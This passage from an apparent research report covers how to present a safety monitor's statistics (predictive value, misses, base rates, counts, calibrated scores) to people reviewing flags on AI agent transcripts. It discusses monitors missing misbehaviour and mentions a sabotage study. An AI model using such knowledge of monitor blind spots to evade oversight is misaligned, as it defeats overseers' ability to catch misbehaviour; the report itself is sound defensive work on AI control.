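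Students also learned after each trial whether their decision had been correct, which overseers rarely do. This feedback did not obviously help the students who had the less useful figures, the hit and correct rejection rates. In Schuler's reanalysis, they relied on 40% of the less reliable detector's silences in the first 25 trials and 36% in the next 25, while students with the predictive values went from 82% to 85%. This resembles the earlier finding that people who started with error rates were slow to learn from outcomes.

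Every group in Du and colleagues' study saw some statistics, so it is unclear whether predictive values helped or the other rates did harm. Schuler ran a follow-up with twice as many trials, giving some people predictive values and others no statistics. People given predictive values adjusted their behaviour slightly faster, but the others performed about as well, apparently because they could learn from the feedback. The detector's actual reliability influenced behaviour more than the information about it did.

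A stated PPV may mostly save time at the start for reviewers who open every flag and soon learn whether it was correct. It should be more useful to users who see a flag once a month and to reviewers whose checks are often inconclusive. Both groups also need information about misses, which they rarely discover themselves.

### Other experiments on disclosure

Earlier studies point in the same direction as Du and colleagues, although few of them compare one statistic with another. In a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, participants used an identification aid to decide whether soldiers were friends or enemies. When the aid identified a soldier as friendly it was always right, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. According to Schuler, participants who knew how often the "unknown" label was right relied on it more appropriately than those who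 didn't, with aids that were 67% and 80% reliable. This supports giving people the PPV rather than no statistic, but it doesn't show that the PPV is better than another statistic.

In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson told people the approximate hit rate of an automatic system. Participants tracked a target, managed fuel and supervised the system, which was meant to correct abnormal gauge readings but sometimes missed them. The researchers described its reliability as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Du and colleagues report no sign that this information improved trust or performance. The evidence is weak because the descriptions were vague and the participants who received no such information came from a previous study.

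Some evidence also supports showing overall accuracy. In a 2016 study by Walliser and colleagues, people who supervised four drones did better when they knew how often the drones' target recognition was correct. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that people thought more highly of an aid after learning how many errors it had made in 200 pictures. People who were not given the count presumably imagined a worse record. Publishing a monitor's errors may therefore not destroy confidence in it, but a count of errors among 200 pictures is much less discouraging than a PPV of 8.3%.

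It also matters whether the figure is right. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people an aid that was correct 75% of the time and told each group it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and another four. At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. Those told 90% had a realistic view after the first day, but those told 60% kept underrating the aid until the end. Even so, the groups differed little in how they used it.

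The stated accuracy figure may have had little effect on behaviour because the participants worked with the aid for days, and because an overall figure doesn't tell people whether to be warier when the aid flags something or when it doesn't. Behaviour did change in the drone study, which varied the kind of statistic. The lasting effect of the 60% figure is a reason not to deliberately understate a monitor's reliability to keep people alert, since this may leave overseers with a poor opinion of the monitor without making them more careful.

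### Why developers report different figures

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes hit and false alarm rates as the developer's view of a detection system and predictive values as the operator's view. The article is for managers who buy such systems for the US defence and homeland security departments. Its example is a scanner that examines 10,100 items of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner finds 90 of the 100 and raises 500 false alarms. Its hit rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 5% look good to a developer, but the operator, who has to open the cargo, finds that 85% of alarms are false.

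Developers have good reasons to prefer the hit rate and false alarm rate. Neither depends on the base rate, so a developer can measure both on a benchmark and use them to compare two versions of a monitor. A company that sells one monitor to fifty customers would need a separate positive predictive value (PPV) for each customer, and it usually knows none of their base rates.

Problems arise when someone copies the developer's figures into instructions for operators. Cazares attributes much of the disabling of alarms to a poor choice of metrics during testing, and gives the example of an American warship in 1987 whose crew had switched off an audible radar warning because someone found its frequent beeps annoying. The operator was looking away when the screen showed an approaching Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors. The buyers could have foreseen that operators would find the alarm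 hard to tolerate if they had seen a PPV measured before deployment.

Cazares suggests using past records or intelligence to estimate the base rate early, while the design can still change. An earlier version of the article, *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2015), adds that buyers should set requirements for hit rate, false alarm rate, PPV and NPV, because leaving out the first two would ignore the developer and leaving out the predictive values would ignore the operator.

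That advice is right for buyers, but operators don't necessarily need to see all four percentages, and a reader could mistake any extra one for the PPV. It makes sense for the developer to publish the hit rate and false alarm rate for each kind of misbehaviour, and for the organisation that runs the monitor to use them to calculate a PPV for its own traffic. Once the organisation has labelled enough flags, it can replace the calculated PPV with a measured one.

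Monitors with several layers, such as OpenAI's, need one more precaution because error statistics can differ between layers. Cazares adds a second scanner that examines only the 590 items flagged by the first. It catches 88 of the 90 real threats among them and raises 20 false alarms, so 81% of the final alarms are correct, up from 15% after the first scanner.

Misses, by contrast, add up across the chain. The first scanner misses 10 of the 100 threats and the second misses 2 more, so 12 get through. An operator who knows only the second scanner's hit rate of 98% would think the system catches almost every threat. Overseers should therefore see both the PPV of the alerts that reach them and the misses of the whole chain.

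European law leaves the choice of metric largely to developers. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy, which arguably include a lower base rate than in testing. Neither article mentions predictive values, so a provider could conclude that reporting a hit rate and a false alarm rate satisfies both. Many monitors of AI agents may also fall outside the high-risk category.

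### A minimum disclosure

Overseers should get at least the PPV, the misses, the base rate, the sample sizes and the date. The disclosure for the invented monitor could contain the following.

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 8.5% of flags were right (95% range 5% to 13%) | Overseers take the hit rate or accuracy for the PPV |
| Misses | The monitor missed 10% of planted cases (95% range 5% to 18%), and an audit of silences found no misses but could not rule out up to 297 among 98,911 | Overseers treat silence as proof that nothing happened |
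| Base rate | About 1 transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, estimated from labelled flags and the planted cases | Overseers apply the PPV to traffic where misbehaviour is much rarer or more common |
| Sample sizes | 200 random flags, 100 planted cases and 1,000 random silences | Overseers give a figure from a small sample too much weight |
| Date | Traffic from 1 to 30 September 2026, with the versions of the monitor and of the model it watches | Overseers rely on figures from before an update |

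Misses replace NPV because NPV would be above 99.9% for almost any monitor when the base rate is this low. A 10% miss rate is equivalent to a 90% hit rate, and Du and colleagues advise against presenting hit rates directly. But they tested hit and correct rejection rates without a PPV beside them. Readers should be less likely to mistake a miss rate for the share of flags that are right when the PPV is shown next to it, although nobody seems to have tested this combination.

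If the PPV is calculated from the developer's error rates, the disclosure should give a range for it, as described earlier. If the PPV comes from labelled flags, the base rate mainly helps overseers see when their own traffic differs from the traffic in which the PPV was measured.

A low PPV may discourage people from responding, especially when they are busy, as the chemical-plant students were in the last experiment. Hiding it would not help for long, since reviewers who open flags soon learn that most are false. It is better to show the PPV next to the reason for checking anyway, which for the invented monitor is that about two hours of work finds one real case. If that is too much work for the reviewers available, the organisation has to change the monitor or its threshold, because showing a different statistic would not reduce the work.

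## Choosing how to display the statistics

Overseers who get the right statistics can still misread them, because people understand the same numbers better in some forms than in others. Psychologists have tested this mostly by checking whether people answer written problems correctly. Organisations also need their overseers to make better decisions about real cases, and far fewer studies have measured whether the form of the statistics helps with that.

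### Six forms for one monitor

Engineers usually describe a monitor in conditional percentages. For the invented monitor, 0.1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Each percentage refers to a different group, which makes it easy to compare two versions of the monitor but hard to see how likely a flagged transcript is to contain misbehaviour. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes a shortcut for people who have only these figures. If bad cases are rare, the hit rate is high and false alarms far outnumber hits, the PPV is close to the base rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here the shortcut gives 0.1% / 1%, or 10%, and the exact value is 8.3%.

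Natural frequencies are counts from one population. For example, of 100,000 transcripts, 100 contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 90 of these. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct. A reader can follow every step, though the counts take longer to read than three percentages. Whole numbers with separate denominators require the same multiplication as percentages. An example is "1 transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 90 in 100 of those and 1 in 100 harmless ones".

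A frequency tree shows how the counts fit inside one another.

```
100,000 transcripts
├── 1,089 flagged
│   ├── 90 contain misbehaviour
│   └── 999 harmless
└── 98,911 not flagged
    ├── 10 contain misbehaviour
    └── 98,901 harmless
```

This tree splits the transcripts by the monitor's output first, so the two numbers that determine the PPV, 90 and 999, are next to each other. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's tree splits cases by the truth first, which makes it clearer where the counts come from but puts those two numbers on different branches.

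A two-by-two table, which engineers call a confusion matrix, contains the same four counts.

| | Contains misbehaviour | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 999 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 98,901 |

A confusion matrix is compact and complete, but people have to know which way to read it. A reviewer who reads down the first column instead of across the first row will get 90% instead of the correct 8.3%. *Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users* (2014) describes having to read by both row and column as tedious and error-prone.

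An icon array uses one symbol per case, with a different symbol for the cases of interest. For the invented monitor's flags, it could be as short as this:

● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○

Readers can see without calculating that one flag in twelve is right. The method fails for rarer events. An ordinary computer screen has about two million pixels, so an array of all 100,000 transcripts would have about 20 pixels per symbol, and the 10 misses would be too small to notice.

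The last form is a verbal label, such as "most flags are false alarms". It is quick to read and hard to misunderstand completely, but it needs a number beside it because it is just as true at a PPV of 40% as at 0.1%. If each check takes ten minutes, finding one real case takes 25 minutes on average at a PPV of 40% and about four working weeks at 0.1%.

### Why counts help

To get the PPV from the three percentages, a reader has to subtract the base rate from 100%, multiply twice, add the results and divide. With natural frequencies, the reader only has to add 90 and 999 and divide 90 by the sum. If the display already shows the total of 1,089 flags, the reader only has to divide.

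The calculation doesn't need a separate base rate because the counts already reflect it. There are only 90 hits because there were only 100 bad transcripts to find, and there are 999 false alarms because there were so many harmless ones. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage illustrate this with a doctor who has no books or statistics. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a disease. Eight of the 10 had a symptom, as did 95 of the others. When a new patient has the symptom, she can use the 8 and the 95 to work out that the chance of disease is 8 in 103, without remembering how common the disease is.

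This works only if the counts come from cases as they naturally occur. On a balanced benchmark with 1,000 bad and 1,000 harmless transcripts, the invented monitor would raise 910 flags, and 900 of them would be right. A panel showing "900 of 910 flags were right" would look like natural frequencies, but it would give overseers a PPV of 98.9%, which applies only when half of all transcripts are bad. Counts from a balanced test have to be rescaled to the real base rate before they are displayed.

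Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the effect on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked on 15 problems in two of four versions, including one problem about breast cancer screening and one about a witness to a taxi accident. An answer counted as correct only if it was exact, apart from rounding, and the student's notes showed a valid method. The table shows the four versions with figures for the invented monitor.

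| Version | Equivalent for the invented monitor | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three percentages | 0.1% are bad; the monitor flags 90% of bad and 1% of harmless transcripts | 16% |
| Two percentages | 1.089% are flagged; 0.09% are both flagged and bad | 28% |
| Three counts | 100 of 100,000 are bad; the monitor flags 90 of those 100 and 999 of the other 99,900 | 46% |
| Two counts | 1,089 of 100,000 are flagged; 90 of 100,000 are both flagged and bad | 50% |

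Using counts instead of percentages roughly doubled or tripled the success rate. Phrasing the percentages as shares of a group ("1% of women have breast cancer") instead of as one person's probability did not help. In a second study, 15 other students used a correct method in roughly one answer in nine with either phrasing. So talking about groups of transcripts is not enough if the statistics are still percentages.

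Counts also help experts. In a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), physicians answered correctly 46% of the time when they received the information as counts, and this format helped in all four diagnostic tasks.

### Why many people still fail

The students in Salzburg did better than most people do. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presents a meta-analysis meant to reconcile twenty years of research. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that the version published in 2017 found average success rates of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. About three quarters of people therefore still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies. Having plenty of time may have helped the Salzburg students, who spent an average of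 73 minutes on the first 15 problems, or about five minutes on each. An overseer with a queue of flags is unlikely to study a panel for that long.

The wrong answers in Salzburg suggest what to avoid in a display. With three percentages, 15% of answers gave the hit rate as the PPV. This fell to 8% with three counts, and the mistake was impossible with two counts because that version showed no hit rate. But with two counts, 22% of answers gave the true positives as a share of everyone instead of as a share of the positives. Someone who did this for the invented monitor would conclude that only 0.09% of flags are right (90 in 100,000) and think a flag nearly worthless. A display should therefore put the 90 correct flags next to the total of 1,089 flags and keep the 100,000 away from both.

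Weber and colleagues also list "frequency phobia" as an obstacle, which suggests that some people avoid working with counts even when they have them. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Counts alone may therefore do little for overseers who are weak at arithmetic, even though they may be the ones who most need a better display.

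This finding also bears on a long dispute about why counts work. *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, sets out the two main positions. On the ecological account, which fits the view of Cosmides and Tooby mentioned earlier, people evolved to process natural frequencies easily and automatically. On the nested-sets account, people reason deliberately, and counts help because they show that the correct flags are a subset of all flags. If the nested-sets account is right, any format that shows the subsets clearly should help, with or without counts.

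Chapman and Liu's result fits the second account better, since an automatic ability should not depend much on numeracy. The Salzburg results are harder to explain with that account. The version with two percentages and the version with two counts both express all positives and true positives as shares of the same population, yet 50% of answers were correct with counts and only 28% with percentages. Nested sets could still explain this difference if people picture a group of 1,089 transcripts much more readily than a group of 1.089%. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* examines two further explanations, the number of steps in the calculation and how well the form of the question matches the form of the data.

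A display can use counts and show the subsets, so a designer doesn't have to settle the dispute. It can also state the PPV, as in "90 of 1,089 flags are right", so that overseers don't have to derive it. Since these experiments all tested whether people can derive a PPV, the low success rates are mainly a reason to state it. The evidence for counts is most relevant when overseers have to work something out for themselves, for instance after the base rate changes.

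### Tests with classifiers and detection aids

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) looked for clearer ways to present the two-by-two table. In interviews and a survey of 102 people, non-experts struggled with the technical terms, the direction in which to read the table, and how the quantities relate. The researchers then tested alternatives on 483 people online, using the record of an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will re-offend. One version kept the table but replaced terms such as "false positive" with descriptions such as "labeled high risk but did not re-offend". Others turned the table into a tree, a bar chart or a flow chart.

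Plain descriptions significantly improved understanding. Of the layouts, flow charts best helped people answer questions correctly, probably because they show people where to start reading. The easiest of the 11 questions asked for a single count, such as how many defendants in one group were labelled high risk and re-offended, so someone could answer those correctly and still be unable to work out a PPV.

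*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) reused the flow chart and the bar chart in a task where people compare two cancer classifiers. The task's designers found it very helpful to add the totals of actual and predicted positives and negatives. For a monitor, these are the numbers of bad, harmless, flagged and unflagged transcripts.

Better answers don't necessarily lead to better decisions, and only a study that records decisions can show whether they do. Du and colleagues describe one by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), which used the task described earlier in which an aid helps people tell friendly soldiers from enemies. The experiment showed the aid's predictive values as either a pie chart or a random mesh, each either integrated with the aid's verdict or separate from it. A random mesh is a patch of small mixed cells whose proportions match the probability.

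Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the integrated display and with the mesh. They also became better at telling the two kinds of soldier apart. The benefit of integration suggests putting a monitor's PPV on the alert itself, where reviewers will see it as they decide. The mesh resembles an icon array, but it is unclear whether a neat row of circles would have the same benefit.

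A good picture of a probability doesn't always help. Du and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), in which people judged whether simulated sonar returns came from a target. Rings on the display showed the probability that a target was present, but did not seem to make people better at distinguishing targets from noise. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise found no significant gain in accuracy from adding probabilities to an AI's predictions, though those probabilities described single cases, not the AI's overall record.

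Another idea is to explain a system's accuracy by analogy, for instance with a weather forecast that is right equally often. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) studied this with loan applications in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. For AI monitors, the approach is limited because it explains overall accuracy, which is almost no guide to whether a flag is correct. An analogy for the PPV might be more useful, such as a smoke alarm that goes off twelve times for every real fire.

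The next table separates the studies that tested knowledge from those that tested decisions.

| Study | Task | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage; Chapman and Liu | Written probability problems | Correct answers |
| Shen and colleagues | Questions about an algorithm's record | Correct answers, time taken and how well people felt they understood |
| Neyedli and colleagues | Identifying soldiers with an aid | Decisions on cases |
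| Fletcher and colleagues | Finding targets in sonar returns | Decisions on cases |
| He and colleagues | Loan applications | Decisions before and after the AI's advice |

The strong evidence for counts comes entirely from the first kind of study. None of the studies that measured decisions compared counts with percentages, so nobody yet knows how much showing counts would improve the way people handle flags.

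### Rare events, uncertain figures and updates

Very small rates are hard to read as percentages. Few people have a feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%, but the difference between 100 and 10 cases out of 100,000 is easy to see. The population should be large enough to make the rarest count a whole number. The invented monitor would miss a tenth of a case in 1,000 transcripts, so that population is too small, but it would miss 10 cases in 100,000.

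Many of the Salzburg students could work with very small rates. In one problem, the base rate was 240 in a million and the correct answer was 0.03%. Of the 30 students who saw its statistics as three counts, 14 used a correct method or a suitable shortcut, about the same share as for all 15 problems.

Risks are easier to compare when they have a common denominator. The chance of misbehaviour is 1 in 12 for a flagged transcript, 1 in 1,000 for a random one and about 1 in 9,900 for an unflagged one. A hurried reader could take 1 in 9,900 for the largest risk because it contains the largest number. It is clearer to say that misbehaviour occurs in about 826 of every 10,000 flagged transcripts, 10 of every 10,000 random ones and 1 of every 10,000 unflagged ones. These figures are good for comparing risks but not for calculating a PPV, because the monitor doesn't produce equal numbers of flagged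 and unflagged transcripts.

Counts also convey how much evidence there is. "17 of 200 flags were right" and "85 of 1,000 flags were right" both mean 8.5%, but the 95% range is roughly 5% to 13% for the first and 7% to 10% for the second. Scaling the first count up to "93 of 1,089 flags were right" loses this advantage, because it suggests that reviewers checked all 1,089. It is better to report the 200 they did check and give the range as a count too, such as "probably between 5 and 13 in every 100".

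When the base rate changes, natural frequencies have to be recalculated. An overseer can do this with the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but not with "90 of 1,089" alone. As described earlier, people who had known the error rates all along coped better with a new problem than people who had learned from outcomes. So it makes sense to keep the developer's rates one click away, even if they don't belong on the alert.

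A panel can also change too often. If the true PPV stayed at 8.3%, estimates from monthly samples of 200 flags would still range from about 4.5% to 12%. Overseers who saw a new figure every month might think the monitor was getting better or worse. Pooling three months of samples would narrow the range to about 6% to 10%. The pool should not include samples from before an update to the monitor.

### A sample panel

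The panel below uses the labelled flags, planted cases and audit from the minimum disclosure. Its first part would appear on each alert, and its second part wherever overseers look when there are no alerts, such as a dashboard.

> **This transcript was flagged**
>
> ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
>
> About 1 flag in 12 is right. Reviewers checked 200 random flags, and 17 were right. The true figure is probably between 5 and 13 in every 100.
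>
> Please check it anyway. A check takes about ten minutes, so two hours of checking finds about one real case.
>
> **No flag does not mean no misbehaviour**
>
> In a test with 100 planted cases, the monitor missed 10. Reviewers also read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts and found no missed cases, but there could still be up to 297 among all 98,911.
>
> About 1 transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour.
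>
> *Traffic from 1 to 30 September 2026. Monitor version 3, watching model version 5. [Show the tree] [Show the developer's error rates]*

The panel shows the PPV directly and never puts the total number of transcripts next to the number of correct flags. It doesn't use terms such as "precision" and "false positive". The tree is optional because most overseers won't need it to decide about a flag.

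| Feature | Closest test | How far the test supports it |
|---|---|---|
| PPV stated outright | Du and colleagues | Predictive values, given as percentages, improved reliance on silence but had no clear effect on compliance |
| Counts instead of percentages | Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | More correct answers when people had to calculate the PPV themselves |
| Plain descriptions | Shen and colleagues | Better understanding of an algorithm's record |
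| Statistics on the alert | Neyedli and colleagues | More appropriate reliance on an aid in a simulated combat task |
| Row of circles | Neyedli and colleagues | Indirect, because they tested a random mesh |
| Tree on request | Shen and colleagues | They tested trees, but flow charts helped more |

None of these studies tested the range, the date or the reason for checking. The reason is perhaps the most important to test, because it is meant to keep a low PPV from discouraging reviewers. An organisation could include it in the panel for only half its reviewers and compare how many flags each group opens.

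## Showing a confidence level or a reason with each flag

The sample panel shows the monitor's overall record, but a reviewer has to judge one transcript at a time. Many monitors can also give information about each transcript, such as a score for how suspicious it looks or a written reason for the flag. This information improves a reviewer's judgement only if the reviewer combines it well with their own reading of the transcript, and in most experiments people have done this poorly.

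### Weighing a flag against one's own reading

After the invented monitor flags a transcript, the odds of misbehaviour are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A reviewer who then finds evidence in the transcript should multiply these odds by how many times as often such evidence appears in flagged bad transcripts as in flagged harmless ones. Misbehaviour becomes more likely than not only if this ratio is above about 11. Without a monitor, the ratio would have to be above 999.

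If reviewers find 80% of flagged bad transcripts suspicious and 10% of flagged harmless ones, they are 8 times as likely to suspect a bad transcript as a harmless one. Their suspicion then raises the odds of misbehaviour to 8 to 11, or a 42% chance. Real reviewers may do much worse. In the sabotage study described earlier, auditors were only about 1.6 times as likely to be suspicious when there was sabotage as when there was none. Suspicion that weak would raise the chance of misbehaviour after a flag from 8% to 12%.

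A reviewer has to compare a flagged transcript with harmless transcripts that were also flagged, because these already look worse than ordinary ones. If a monitor flags transcripts in which an agent deletes files, most of its false alarms will contain deletions too. A reviewer who grows more suspicious on seeing a deletion is counting the same evidence twice. A user's instruction to delete those files would be new evidence if the monitor had not read it.

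As described earlier, a flag can be worth acting on even when it is probably false. If missing a real case does 20 times as much harm as escalating a harmless one, the reviewer should dismiss a flag only if their own evidence favours a harmless explanation by at least about 2 to 1.

Signal detection theory sets a limit on how much a reviewer and a monitor can gain from each other. If they judge independently and each opinion gets the right weight, their combined d' is

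√(d'₁² + d'₂²).

If the invented monitor has a d' of 3.6 and a reviewer has a d' of 2, their combined d' is √(3.6² + 2²), or about 4.1. At the same false alarm rate of 1%, the pair would catch 96 of the 100 bad transcripts instead of 90. This is an upper limit, because the reviewer would have to read all 100,000 transcripts and know the monitor's exact score for each one.

The gain also depends heavily on the reviewer and the monitor making independent mistakes. If their assessments of transcripts of the same kind have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible combined d' is about 3.6, no better than the monitor's own.

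### How far people fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this ideal. Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether speckled images were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes alone and sometimes with an aid that was right 93% of the time (a d' of 3). They knew the aid's accuracy and learned after each image whether they had answered correctly. In the first and third experiments, the aid showed its verdict with a number for the strength of its evidence, but in the second it showed only the verdict.

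Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had always copied the aid's answers. A person with a d' of 2 who combined their own judgement perfectly with the aid's would have reached a d' of 3.6 and been right about 96% of the time.

The numbers made no detectable difference to how much the aid helped. The aid raised participants' d' by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with numbers, and by 0.55 in the one without. Yet the numbers were highly informative. Given how the researchers generated them, "Orange 2.14" was evidence of about 600 to 1 for orange, while "Orange 0.2" was evidence of less than 2 to 1. Participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but that was enough for them to follow the aid when the number was high and rely on their own judgment when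 it was low. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the numbers to save effort.

*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) compared cues shown as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, and confidence in words with or without a graphic. People performed similarly, and poorly, with all of them. A likelihood ratio states the strength of the evidence directly, so the difficulty of interpreting a number like 2.14 can't fully explain the poor performance.

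People do respond to an aid in the right direction. In the 2017 experiments, they needed less evidence to answer "orange" when the aid favoured orange, but they shifted their criterion only about half as far as they should have. When an aid is right 93% of the time, a person should overrule it only if their own evidence against it is stronger than 13 to 1. These participants overruled it at about 3.5 to 1. (The data fit almost equally well if each person settled disagreements at random, siding with the aid at their own fixed rate. Bartlett and McCarley find this less plausible, because it would mean that participants had no consistent tendency in how much they used the aid.)

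This habit led participants to underuse a good aid, but it could make reviewers too quick to believe the invented monitor's flags. If reviewers also shifted only half as far as they should, they would treat a flag as correct on evidence of about 3 to 1 instead of 11 to 1, when the chance of misbehaviour was only about 1 in 5. This extrapolates from snap judgements about colours to slow reading of transcripts, and nobody seems to have tested it on rare cases.

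People fall furthest short of ideal performance when the aid is good. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two better aids improved performance, but people came closest to ideal performance with the 60% aid, because an aid only slightly better than chance deserves little weight anyway.

Experts have similar trouble. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they counted shared evidence twice because they treated the predictions as independent of their own reading. They did do better when they were given information that the AI lacked. For people reviewing a monitor's flags, information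 the monitor lacked, perhaps the user's full request or the network logs, may likewise be more useful than a probability.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with AI help. Organisations already rely on the AI alone for some cases when they let a monitor clear the transcripts it doesn't flag. But they can't let a monitor with a PPV of 8.3% confirm misbehaviour without human review.

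### Alarms with several levels

Some experiments have found that alarms with several levels help people, though such alarms should be useless if people ignore graded information. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed these alarms in 1988 and tested one with four levels, from no alarm to an urgent one. It improved how people divided their attention between two tasks, but only four people took part.

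Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 people in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. A two-level alarm showed a red light for every suspect container. A three-level alarm raised the same number of alerts but divided them into red alarms, 88% of which were right, and less certain amber warnings. People trusted the three-level alarm more, complied with its red alarms more often, and did better at both the inspection and the arithmetic. Being able to check containers improved inspection with both systems, but checking lowered arithmetic scores only with the two-level one.

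The invented monitor could have two levels of flag too. If its scores follow the bell curves described earlier, a second threshold at 3.61 would divide the 1,089 flags like this:

| Level | Flags | Right | Share right | Checking time per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 65 | 50 | 77% | 13 minutes |
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 40 | 4% | 4.3 hours |

A reviewer who starts with the urgent flags finds 50 real cases in the first 11 hours, compared with about five for a reviewer who opens flags in random order. But busy reviewers may learn to skip the ordinary flags, which contain 40 of the 90 real cases that the monitor catches.

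Other studies found no benefit. In a 2007 cockpit simulation, Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage of a three-level alert over a two-level one. But the levels reflected the distance between aircraft, so they may have conveyed urgency more than the chance that the alert was right. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) reports four experiments in which more false alarms made people worse at steering and at remembering information, and a three-level alert did not prevent this. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared a two-level alarm with three- and four-level ones in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Bartlett and McCarley count this among the studies that failed to replicate the benefit.

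These results are easier to reconcile if we separate choosing which case to open from judging it. To choose, a reviewer only has to know that urgent flags come first. Judging the case means weighing the flag's confidence level against the transcript, which people get wrong. Participants in the plant study never had to do this. They either checked a container and learned the truth, or had no evidence except the light and could act on red. The people who sorted blue and orange images always had their own evidence and no other task, so a graded aid could help them only by improving how they weighed its advice against that evidence.

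### Turning a score into a probability

A monitor's score of 0.9 usually doesn't mean a 90% chance of misbehaviour. A score is calibrated if it matches how often cases with that score turn out to be bad, so that 30% of the transcripts with a score of 0.3 contain misbehaviour. Developers often train a monitor on equal numbers of bad and harmless examples. A score calibrated on that mixture is far too high for real traffic, where misbehaviour is much rarer, and a benchmark's precision is too high for the same reason. If 1 in 1,000 real transcripts contained misbehaviour, a score of 0.9 would mean a chance of only 0.9%.

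A calibrated probability for each flag could tell reviewers much more than the overall PPV. In the bell-curve version of the invented monitor, the overall PPV is 8.3%, but a flag just above the threshold of 2.33 has a 0.7% chance of being right, and a flag with a score of 4.5 has a 94% chance. The reviewer would need evidence of about 150 to 1 in favor of the first flag before believing it, and about 17 to 1 against the second before dismissing it.

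To calibrate a monitor, people label a sample of cases and work out what share is bad at each level of the score. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a stepped curve that never falls as the score rises. Calibration requires enough labels at every level. For example, a random sample of 200 flags would include only about 12 of the invented monitor's 65 urgent flags. If 9 of those 12 were right, the 95% range for the share of urgent flags that are right would run from about 43% to 95%. Labeling all 65 would be better, and would take about 11 hours. Like a PPV, the calibration goes out of date when the monitor or the base rate changes.

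A language model used as a monitor may not produce a score, but developers can ask it how confident it is, or run it many times and count how often it gives the same answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Asking the model for its confidence and then adjusting that number with isotonic regression produced the most accurate probabilities.

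If 8.3% of flags are right, a panel that showed 8.3% on every flag would be calibrated but would not help anyone choose between flags. Xu and colleagues found that on three sets of deception tasks, which are the closest to a safety monitor's work, the model was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Before showing confidence levels, an organisation should check, for each kind of misbehaviour, that flags with higher confidence levels are right more often.

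If they are, it makes sense to show a few levels, each with a count from past flags, such as "of 65 recent flags at this level, 50 were right". More precision would not help reviewers who use numbers as the participants in the colour experiments did, and a small sample of labels could not support it.

### When the monitor gives its reasons

A written reason can save a reviewer time, but it can also persuade them of something false if the monitor is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied this in fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). An AI searched the web and rated whether sentences written by another AI were accurate. Its confidence was the share of its repeated attempts that gave the same verdict, and this measure was fairly well calibrated.

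Overall, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But when its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those cases to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, even though the raters never saw the AI's confidence level.

The researchers then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth group no help. The table shows how raters did on the low-confidence cases.

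| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
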